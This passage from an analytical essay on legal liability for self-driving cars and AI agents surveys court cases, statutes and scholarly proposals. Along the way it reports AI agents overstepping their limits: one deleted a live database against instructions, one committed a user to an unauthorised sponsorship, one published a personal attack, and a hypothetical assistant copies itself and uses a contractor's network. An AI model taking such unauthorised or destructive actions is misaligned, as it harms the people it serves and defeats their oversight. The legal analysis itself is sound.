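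The label is also no defence to a product claim, as the Key Largo verdict showed. The EU directive does not mention automation levels. It also bars companies from excluding liability to injured people by contract, so a clause making the driver responsible at all times would not defeat a victim's claim. In Germany, a car's keeper is strictly liable for Level 2 cars too. The label matters more to the driver, who can be prosecuted and may have to share the blame for their own injuries. It can also influence what a court thinks people were entitled to expect from the car.

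Britain has tried to stop developers from marketing cars as self-driving while leaving drivers responsible for them. From January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons, companies may not use terms such as "self-driving", "autonomous driving" or "drive itself" to market a car to British users unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. The ban appears to rule out the name "Full Self-Driving" for a Level 2 system. "Autopilot" is not one of the restricted terms, but a separate offence covers any business communication likely to mislead users into thinking that an unauthorised car can safely drive itself. These rules should make drivers less likely to overestimate a system when they buy it. They will do less to limit the trust that grows over a month of uneventful driving, as it did in the Volvo study.

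A legislature could tie the driver's duty to the car's design as well as its label. For example, a developer might lose the right to blame an inattentive driver unless its car monitored the driver's eyes and would not operate outside its operational design domain. Tesla's 2019 Autopilot would have failed both conditions. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise would have met them but was still involved in two fatal crashes, so courts would also have to judge how well the safeguards worked.

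## How existing law treats AI agents and the people behind them

Britain and Germany have laws that set out who is liable when a self-driving car causes harm. Neither has such a law for AI agents doing office work on a computer, so their courts, like those in the United States, have to rely mostly on the general law of negligence, product liability, contract and employment.

That law is harder to apply to an agent than to a car, partly because more companies are involved. A model developer trains the underlying language model. An application builder turns it into an agent by adding instructions, tools and permissions, such as access to a database. Both are developers in the sense used so far. The deployer puts the agent to work, and one of the deployer's employees supervises the agent by approving actions on a screen or reading a log afterwards.

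The task is also more open-ended than driving. Staying on the road is a clear requirement for both a driver and a partly automated car, but an employee may tell an agent to "tidy up the customer database" and leave it to work out what that means. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe such agents as choosing the means while the user sets the ends. They argue that the human and machine contributions become impossible to separate, which undermines any law that has to trace harm to its source.

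That argument goes too far for many accidents. A log can show the request, the approval and the command that did the damage, and the Key Largo jurors divided the fault without an exact method of separating the car's contribution from the driver's. The argument is stronger when the request was vague, because people would still disagree about whose mistake it was, even with a perfect log.

Finally, AI agents often cause purely financial losses, which are harder to recover under American law than losses from a physical injury, such as when a car hits a pedestrian. Under the economic loss rule, a person who has lost only money often cannot sue a company for negligence unless the two had a contract or some other special relationship. Strict product liability generally requires an injury or damage to property other than the product itself.

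### The deployer answers for its software

The best-known decision about a deployer arose from a chatbot's answer about a refund worth a few hundred dollars. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications made after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the refund.

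In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer a misleading answer. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, with C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

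Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, which would in effect have made the customer responsible for supervising its chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The decision binds no court, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley thought it "only rather superficially analyzed" (Hedley, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal found that the airline had been careless without saying what testing would have been enough, which comes close to making a deployer liable for every wrong answer. A better-prepared company might have done better, since Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and relied on contract terms that it never produced. Moffatt did not claim against whoever supplied the software, so the tribunal had no reason to consider a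 developer's share of the liability.

### When the software company is the agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. An AI agent does not meet this definition. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. A deployer is liable for its employee's careless approval because the employee works for it, and can be liable for the software's actions because the software is its tool.

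The company that supplies the software can be an agent, however, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing the legal consequences. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's platform. He was turned down for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

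In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue disparate impact claims, which concern practices that screen out a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. She thought the software, as Mobley described it, took part in hiring decisions rather than mechanically applying each employer's criteria. Otherwise, she wrote, companies could "escape liability for hiring decisions" by handing them to someone else or to AI (quoted in Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

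Agency law requires an agent to be under its principal's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or watch them operate. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, even if nobody uses it. Employers can switch off or reconfigure features, audit the results, override individual decisions or cancel the contract. This reading of the law is sensible, but almost any software customer can cancel a contract, so control alone would make a great many suppliers agents. Chang therefore also asks how much the software influences the decision. A company whose software scores or rejects applicants could be an agent, but one that supplies only a database of them would not be.

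Workday's main factual defence is that people supervised the software. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in filings of November 10, 2026, the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject. This defence is good if recruiters read the applications and made up their own minds, but it largely fails if the software rejected people before anyone opened their files, as Mobley alleges, because the recruiters would then have been supervisors in name only.

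Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This casts some doubt on whether the feature caused those outcomes. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, so similar reports do not show that the rejection rates were equal.

No court has yet found that the software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in 2026 a judge also refused to dismiss claims under California law. Workday now wants the age group broken up and opposes the plaintiffs' proposed wider classes, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Workday also argues that the federal age law does not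 protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share, according to HR Dive.

A win for Mobley would not automatically help someone harmed by an AI agent's error. The words "any agent" come from discrimination statutes, and ordinary accident law has no equivalent. Under accident law, a supplier is liable for its own negligence or for a defective product.

### Whether software is a product

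Strict liability covers products, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The leading decision on AI arose from the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become dependent on chatbots in the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, the developer's founders and Google, which had licensed the developer's technology. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product.

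Courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, so a publisher is not strictly liable for what a book inspires a reader to do. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that the company's app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than from ideas it conveyed. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages, that its characters imitated human mannerisms, and that users could not exclude indecent content. The court relied partly on a Florida case in which a pedestrian claimed that the Lyft app had distracted a driver, because that claim also concerned the app itself.

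The court also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control. That is an ordinary negligence claim, and it would survive even if a higher court decided that software is not a product.

This distinction helps people harmed by AI agents. A chatbot produces words, so its developer can argue that the harm came from ideas. When an agent deletes a file or transfers money, the complaint is about what the software did. A missing confirmation step looks much more like a missing safety guard than a passage in a book.

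But the order decided only that the lawsuit could continue. Fortune (2026) reported that the defendants agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and other families' cases, with no admission of liability in the filings. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and no jury divided the fault between Character.AI, which developed the app, and Google. That division could matter a great deal to a victim, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Anyone who now wins against it may have to collect most of the money from a richer company.

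### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred a defence much like Air Canada's. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This applies to every company in the chain and to the employee who used the agent. A legislative analysis gives the examples of an AI that misdiagnoses a patient or produces defamatory text, which a defendant might otherwise claim had acted independently.

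The ban still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". If an agent emails a client's confidential file to a stranger, its developer cannot deny responsibility on the grounds that the agent acted by itself. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent sending the file, though that argument may rest on much the same facts. It can also argue that an employee approved the email.

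AB 316 bars defendants from shifting blame to the AI, but it leaves the jury to divide the blame among everyone else. An AI is probably not a "person or entity", so its share has to go to someone else, and the law gives no guidance on whom. Some of that share could fall on the employee who approved the action, a shift known as "blame leakage".

The law is likely to change the outcome for few defendants, since the defence failed in *Moffatt* without any statute against it. Its main value may be that it settles the point early and cheaply. Connecticut has a similar rule for employers, who have not been able to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 1, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

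### Europe's oversight duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates supervision directly, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer.

The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the Act, the provider should also help them stay aware of automation bias. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

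Together these duties cover most of what a supervisor needs to prevent harm, but they do not guarantee enough time to intervene. An overseer with a stop button and full authority supervises in name only if the agent finishes before they can press it.

The Act set most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027, at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

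The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not divide liability for a victim's loss. Regulators can fine a company that breaches them, but the Act gives injured people no right to compensation. A victim has to claim under national law or the new Product Liability Directive, where a missing stop button can be evidence of carelessness or a defect. Most agents that write software or manage ordinary business files are not high-risk, so these rules do not protect the employee who approves their actions.

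### Lawyers who sign what an AI wrote

Among people who supervise AI, courts have the longest record of dealing with lawyers. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule predates language models and applies regardless of who or what wrote the draft.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, in June 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge said there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the citations and for standing by them after the court questioned them.

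Penalties have since become harsher, and they also reach people who never used the tool. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers from a large firm and removed them from the case. One had added invented citations from ChatGPT to two filings. The other two had put their names to the filings without checking the additions. The judge thought fines were not deterring such conduct.

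The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material submitted to courts. It held roughly 700 decisions by the end of 2025 and passed 1,000 during the first half of 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer, and not all ended in a penalty. Judges and opponents have learned to look for false citations, so part of the increase probably comes from better detection. Still, the growth suggests the threat of punishment has not made people check reliably, even when checking takes only a few minutes.

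Lawyers are an easy case for the law because they can see every citation, have the training to check it, and usually have the time, and nobody can file without a signature. An office worker who has to approve dozens of an agent's commands in an afternoon also has to sign off, but may not have the information, training or time to check each one, so it would be a mistake to treat every click on "approve" like a lawyer's signature.

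Professional discipline also does not divide fault between the lawyer and the developer. The signature rule applies only to lawyers, their firms and the parties, so a judge using it has no reason to ask whether the developer should have made its chatbot check citations against a legal database. A client who lost a case because of an invented citation could sue the lawyer for malpractice, and the lawyer could in theory seek contribution from the developer.

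### Doctors whose approval is phased out

Medicine normally works in a similar way. A doctor who follows an AI's advice must still show the care of a competent doctor, and the AI's mistake is not an excuse if such a doctor would have caught it. Utah is now testing the gradual removal of the doctor from the process.

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

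The same error would lead to different claims at each stage. Suppose the AI prescribes a cream to someone with a known allergy to it:

- If this is the 50th patient, a physician approved the prescription, and the patient can say that a careful physician would have noticed the allergy.
- If it is the 300th, the physician sees the mistake only afterwards. The physician could not have prevented the first dose but may be at fault for not telling the patient to stop.
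- If it is the 5,000th and falls outside the sample, no physician ever saw it. The claim is then mainly against Nolla, as both developer and deployer.

This is more honest than keeping a doctor to click through thousands of approvals, which gives the false impression that someone is checking them. It also leaves the company with fewer people to blame. A doctor could still be liable for missing a pattern of errors in the weekly samples, but a person can realistically check those.

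The pilot suits a low-risk treatment. The AI can choose only from a short list of products that patients put on their skin, so most mistakes should be minor and reversible. And 500 supervised patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 2,000 patients, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

### Contracts and insurance

Companies in the chain can agree among themselves who bears a loss, and developers usually write the terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use are typical. The company told users to evaluate the output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate, and limited its total liability to the larger of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Business customers also agreed to indemnify OpenAI by paying for certain claims that others brought against it over the customer's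 use of the service.

The review clause helps the developer argue that any missed error was the user's fault. The cap limits what the developer owes its customer even if that argument fails. The indemnity can make the customer responsible for a third party's claim against the developer. Large customers can often negotiate better terms. Several developers also promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover other losses, such as when an agent deletes data.

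A contract that divides liability does not normally bind a victim who never signed it, and courts may refuse to enforce a liability cap after gross negligence or fraud. They also tend to read an indemnity narrowly when a company tries to use it to cover losses from its own negligence. A clause requiring human review may also give a developer little protection against an outside victim's claim if the developer's own tests show that reviewers miss most dangerous actions.

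A deployer left with the loss will turn to its insurer. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered insurers optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for other kinds of business policy, including professional liability. Insurers worry that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, a risk they cannot spread as they do with ordinary car crashes. A few insurers, however, now sell policies specifically for AI errors. Cover therefore depends on the deployer's own policy, and two businesses with the same agent and the same accident may have quite different cover.

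### An agent deletes a client's records

In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data, but the following hypothetical case assumes that the victim cannot.

A bookkeeping firm in California uses an agent to manage its clients' files. An employee asks it to "clean up the old records" for one client. The agent requests approval to "remove outdated entries", and the employee approves. The agent then deletes seven years of records, including current ones, and the firm has no usable backup. Rebuilding the records and lost business cost the client $500,000. The firm paid the application builder $12,000 over the past year, and their contract caps the builder's liability at that amount.

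The client's best claim is against the firm, which had a contract to look after the records and a duty to do so carefully. AB 316 stops the firm from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. Proving that its employee could not have known what the agent would do would not help the firm much, because the firm gave the agent permission to delete files and kept no backup. The firm probably owes the whole $500,000, unless its contract with the client has its own cap or the lost business was not foreseeable.

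The employee may have been careless too, but the client has little reason to sue someone who probably cannot pay. California law also generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. The employee is therefore more likely to lose their job than to face a court judgment.

The wording on the screen matters more in the next dispute, between the firm and the application builder. The employee could not tell from "Remove outdated entries" that the deletion would be permanent or include current records, so the firm can argue that the builder made meaningful approval impossible. If the screen had read "permanently delete 48,000 records", the builder could fairly argue that the employee should have stopped. But even if the firm wins this argument, the cap limits its recovery to $12,000.

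The client did not agree to that cap and could try to sue the builder and the model developer directly. The law is least settled on these claims. A court would have to decide whether the agent is a product, whether deleted data count as damaged property or only as a financial loss, and whether either company owed a duty to its customer's client. *Garcia* helps answer the first question, but courts have disagreed about the second. The client would also have to show that the model developer did something wrong. A general-purpose model that misunderstands "old" may not be defective if its developer told builders to add safeguards against deletion.

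Suppose the client overcomes those obstacles, and a jury assigns 50% of the fault to the firm (including its employee), 40% to the builder and 10% to the model developer. The table shows who ends up paying if all three can afford it.

| Outcome | Firm | Application builder | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client can sue only the firm, which recovers the capped amount from the builder | $488,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
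| Client can sue all three, and each bears its own share | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Client can sue all three, but the firm has to indemnify both developers | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the first and third rows, the contracts determine almost everything, and the jury's view of the builder's design hardly matters. The builder then has little financial reason to make the approval screen clearer, unless customers notice the problem and leave.

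The client cares more about whether the firm can pay. Suppose the firm has only $100,000 and its insurance excludes AI. A client who can sue only the firm recovers at most $112,000, including the $12,000 from the builder. If the client can sue the firm and both developers, it can collect the remaining $400,000 from the developers in California, which applies joint and several liability to financial losses. In Florida, where each defendant pays only its own share, the developers would owe $250,000 between them, and the client would recover $350,000.

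## Proposed liability rules for AI agents

In the bookkeeping example, contracts and the firm's ability to pay mattered more than who had made the mistake. Several proposals would change that. Four questions help to compare them: whether the developer gains by making the agent safer, whether the supervisor gains by watching where watching helps, whether the victim is compensated, and whether the rule rewards companies for keeping a human in place only to take the blame.

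| Rule | Developer gains from safety? | Supervisor gains from watching? | Victim paid? | Rewards a human kept for blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | Yes | Little | Yes, if the developer can pay | No |
| Developer pays if careless, with protection if certified | Up to the certified standard | Yes, if they have money to lose | Often not, if the developer has a certificate | Yes |
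| Developer pays for defects (AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill) | Yes, if victims can prove defects | Little | Usually | Somewhat |
| Deployer pays, as for an employee | Only if customers demand it | Through the employer | Yes, if the deployer can pay | Not for the deployer |
| Each party pays for what it could control | Yes | Yes | Only with insurance behind it | No |

### Who should pay the victim

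The simplest proposal is to hold developers strictly liable, so that injured people don't have to prove a defect. As Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*, the law professor David Vladeck argued in 2014 that this may be the only stable rule for advanced autonomous machines. In the economic model of care, a developer that bears the whole loss has a full incentive to prevent it. An approval step that catches few mistakes is then useless to the developer, because the approver's carelessness no longer reduces what the developer owes.

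The drawback is that deployers and supervisors may take less care. The bookkeeping firm could keep no backups, let an agent delete files and leave the developer to pay for the loss. If the developer could recover part of its payment from a careless firm, the firm would have more reason to be careful.

The opposite approach keeps negligence law but protects developers that pass an outside check. For example, the original version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, nobody would have been liable except for intentional misconduct.

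The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. Supporters answered that independent experts can update safety standards faster than government agencies.

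The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, first agreed to a weaker protection, under which courts would presume that a certified system's developer had taken due care unless the victim offered evidence to the contrary. The final law contains neither protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office.

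The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Judge Bloom treated industry standards in much the same way in the Key Largo case. A careful developer can therefore show jurors an audit, but they can still find the developer liable. The audit could mislead them if it confirmed that a human approves each action but did not measure how many bad actions the human catches.

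Virginia enacted a framework for verifiers in April 2026, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license them. A draft federal bill released in June 2026 would also license them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee that day. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

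The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat every AI system as a product, which would end one of the disputes in *Garcia*. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties, and defects that make the system unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Victims could claim for purely financial losses, and developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. The bookkeeping firm's client could therefore sue the application builder for its lost business, and the $12,000 cap on the builder's liability might be unenforceable.

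A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. To help victims get compensation, a deployer would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment from that developer.

The bill is weaker on supervision. A company that asks an employee to review far too many approvals has neither modified the agent nor intentionally misused it, so a victim would have to sue that company under state law. The bill does not specify how much a supervisor's mistake reduces what the developer owes, so a developer could still argue that the approval caused the harm.

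Another proposal would make deployers liable for agents much as employers are liable for employees. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin give the best-known argument for something like this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on intent, and Ayres and Balkin think current AI has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape liability by giving work to software. They would judge the software's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it to those standards, so that replacing a worker with an agent would not reduce the care a company owes.

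If a firm would be liable for a human bookkeeper's careless deletion, it would also be liable for the agent's. The client would not have to find out why the agent did it, and the firm would have good reason to keep backups. But Ayres and Balkin also want to hold designers responsible, which a rule aimed only at deployers would not do. A small firm may be unable to pay, and the agent's developer would notice the loss only if customers complained or left.

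The comparison with employees also does not settle what counts as carelessness by an agent. An agent may delete 48,000 records in seconds for a reason no employee would have, yet avoid mistakes that employees often make.

### Reading fault from the agent's design

Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor instead, which can lead to the opposite result. Someone who hires a contractor sets the goal, leaves the method to the contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. An AI agent's user also leaves the method to the agent. Since the agent has no money, Yao would make the developer or deployer liable for giving it dangerous abilities without adequate limits.

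Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people, but not to make a payment of that size. In Yao's view, liability depends on whether Heyneman had a meaningful chance to check the commitment before the agent made it.

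Yao would have courts examine the harmful step itself by putting four questions to the agent's log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Did the step stay within the permissions the human had granted?
- Was it irreversible, legally or financially serious, or likely to affect outsiders, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

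The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, so the contractor comparison applies. If an agent replaces the user's goal with a different one, Yao would release the user from liability and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao's "reasonable agent" standard judges how developers build agents, despite its name. A developer meets it by including four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
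- It shows its sources and uncertainty when people are likely to rely on its advice.
- During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- It keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, approvals and actions.

If records are missing, courts could hold that against whoever controlled the logging. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault, but Yao would not treat that choice as permission for everything the agent does. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to blog and did not review the post. Yao would consider how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent, but the developer could still be liable for letting it publish such attacks without review.

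One advantage of the standard is that jurors can check whether a confirmation step exists without understanding how a language model works. But the step may achieve very little. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The standard would be better if it also required the developer to show that the step catches errors.

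In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose judging fault by three features of an agent. The goals it was built to pursue are evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what its developer could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of care. They judge the safeguards with a formula from a 1947 American case, which, like the economic model, compares a precaution's cost with the expected harm. If an agent's log shows a 2% chance of destroying records worth $500,000, the expected loss is $10,000, so a confirmation step costing a few dollars is worthwhile.

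Mukherjee and Chang's main example is CreatorBot, an imaginary agent that a user asks for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy protected material. Mukherjee and Chang draw the events as a graph whose arrows are weighted heavy, moderate or light. They give the developer's arrow a heavy weight because they suppose that the developer put speed ahead of legal compliance, that its tests had exposed the problem, and that CreatorBot logged a warning of probable copyright infringement but carried on.

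An innocent user bears little liability, especially if CreatorBot never disclosed that it had launched the ScraperBots, because the developer's design then caused the user's ignorance. A user who tells CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions also bears heavy liability.

This method deals well with nominal supervisors, because it traces a supervisor's ignorance to whoever hid the information. It is less useful for dividing damages, since two heavy arrows could mean 50% each or 80% and 20%. The method could also discourage developers from recording warnings that victims might use against them, unless courts penalise missing logs, as Yao suggests.

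Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they say that a developer who trains a system on data reflecting known risks cannot claim ignorance of them. A large model's training data describe nearly every known risk, so almost any harm would count as foreseeable.

### Holding the agents themselves accountable

The rules discussed so far all make a person or company pay. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this will not be enough. They imagine a man in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's access points. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody accepts responsibility for the one that authorised the connection.

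Arbel and colleagues call linking each action to a human "thin" identification. "Thick" identification means telling apart lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They give the example of a Walmart employee who commits murder. It would be strange if the law could hold only Walmart liable, since the employee knew the plan and could most easily have prevented the killing. Like Walmart, an AI agent's user may have been careful but unable to predict the agent's decisions, and checking every one would remove the benefit of using an agent.

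One proposal would create a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by identifiable humans and run by AI agents. It could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its official actions would need a digital certificate. Agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and paying damages would leave an A-corp with less of both. Its managers would therefore avoid causing harm and would share control only with agents they trusted. Badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money.

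This could work for agents that pursue long-term goals and respond to losing resources. It would have little effect on an agent that runs for twenty minutes to clean up one database and has nothing to lose. An A-corp with few assets also could not pay a large claim. Its owners could be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but otherwise the victim might get nothing. An underfunded A-corp could then take the blame much as a nominal supervisor does now.

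Mukherjee and Chang reject legal personhood for AI and cite critics who fear that it would shield human developers. Idaho and Utah already prohibit AI personhood, though an A-corp would give legal status to a company rather than to the AI. Thin identification is more useful for now, because it leads victims to someone who can pay and take precautions. The argument for A-corps will get stronger if agents work for months with little human involvement.

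### Harms too large to pay for

Even the richest developer could not pay for the worst AI disasters people fear, and such a disaster might leave no courts to order payment. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more in a $5 trillion disaster than in a $100 billion one, so ordinary liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems. After smaller accidents that revealed a risk of something much worse, he would add punitive damages without requiring victims to prove malice or recklessness. These damages would reflect the disaster that could have happened, so developers would pay for the extreme risk while they were still able to.

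Suppose a new agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 million, but the developer expects to pay only $100,000, leaving a gap of $4.9 million. If there is also a 1% chance of a related $20 million accident, a court would have to add $490 million in punitive damages after that accident to close the gap.

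This calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of disaster were one in 10 million, the right award would be $49 million, and if it were one in 100,000, the award would be $4.9 billion. Courts already make rough estimates in other cases, and ignoring the danger treats its probability as zero. But companies would struggle to plan for an award that could reasonably vary a hundredfold.

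The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more will be acceptable, and $490 million is more than 24 times $20 million. Weil's plan would probably need new legislation, but legislation could not override the constitutional limit.

Weil would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. An insurer that charges more for risky designs can give a developer a reason to prevent losses it could not pay itself. Suppose a start-up with $1 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $100,000 precaution would halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $250,000 but the start-up's own expected loss by only $5,000. If the start-up had to buy full insurance at a price equal to the expected harm, the precaution would cut its premium from $500,000 to $250,000,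 so it would take the precaution.

Yao suggests that insurers should charge less for agents with confirmation steps and good logs. That depends on insurers knowing which safeguards work, and some are instead excluding AI from their standard policies. No insurer could cover a $5 trillion loss, so compulsory insurance would need a limit, and punitive damages would still have to address the risk above it.

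The $500,000 premium would take half of the start-up's assets, which is why small developers object. Keeping the product off the market is the right result if it is worth less than the harm it risks. But if the insurer charges too much because it lacks data, the rule favours large companies that can cover their own losses.

Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to a model can monitor its use, charge for the risk and withdraw it, but a developer that publishes the model can do none of this for copies that others run. Strict liability could stop developers from publishing models even where publication is useful, while a full exemption would leave some victims with nobody to sue. One compromise would hold the developer liable for dangers it should have found before release, and hold whoever runs or modifies a copy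 liable for their later choices.

Strict liability can also delay systems that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent would bring $3 million of benefits to its buyers and $4 million to other people, and cause $5 million of harm. Releasing it would leave society $2 million better off, but the developer would lose money, because it would have to pay for the harm and could charge buyers at most $3 million. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that if the law makes deployers strictly liable without a practical way to manage and insure the risk, fewer of them will use agents.

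### Matching liability to control

None of these rules gives a supervisor a good reason to watch exactly where watching helps. A rule that matched liability to control would come closer, and it resembles what Beckers and colleagues recommended for drivers. A supervisor would answer only for a harm they could see coming, understand and stop, with enough time and authority to do so. Courts could apply the rule in three steps:

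1. The company that relies on the supervisor's approval proves that the supervisor could have prevented the harm.
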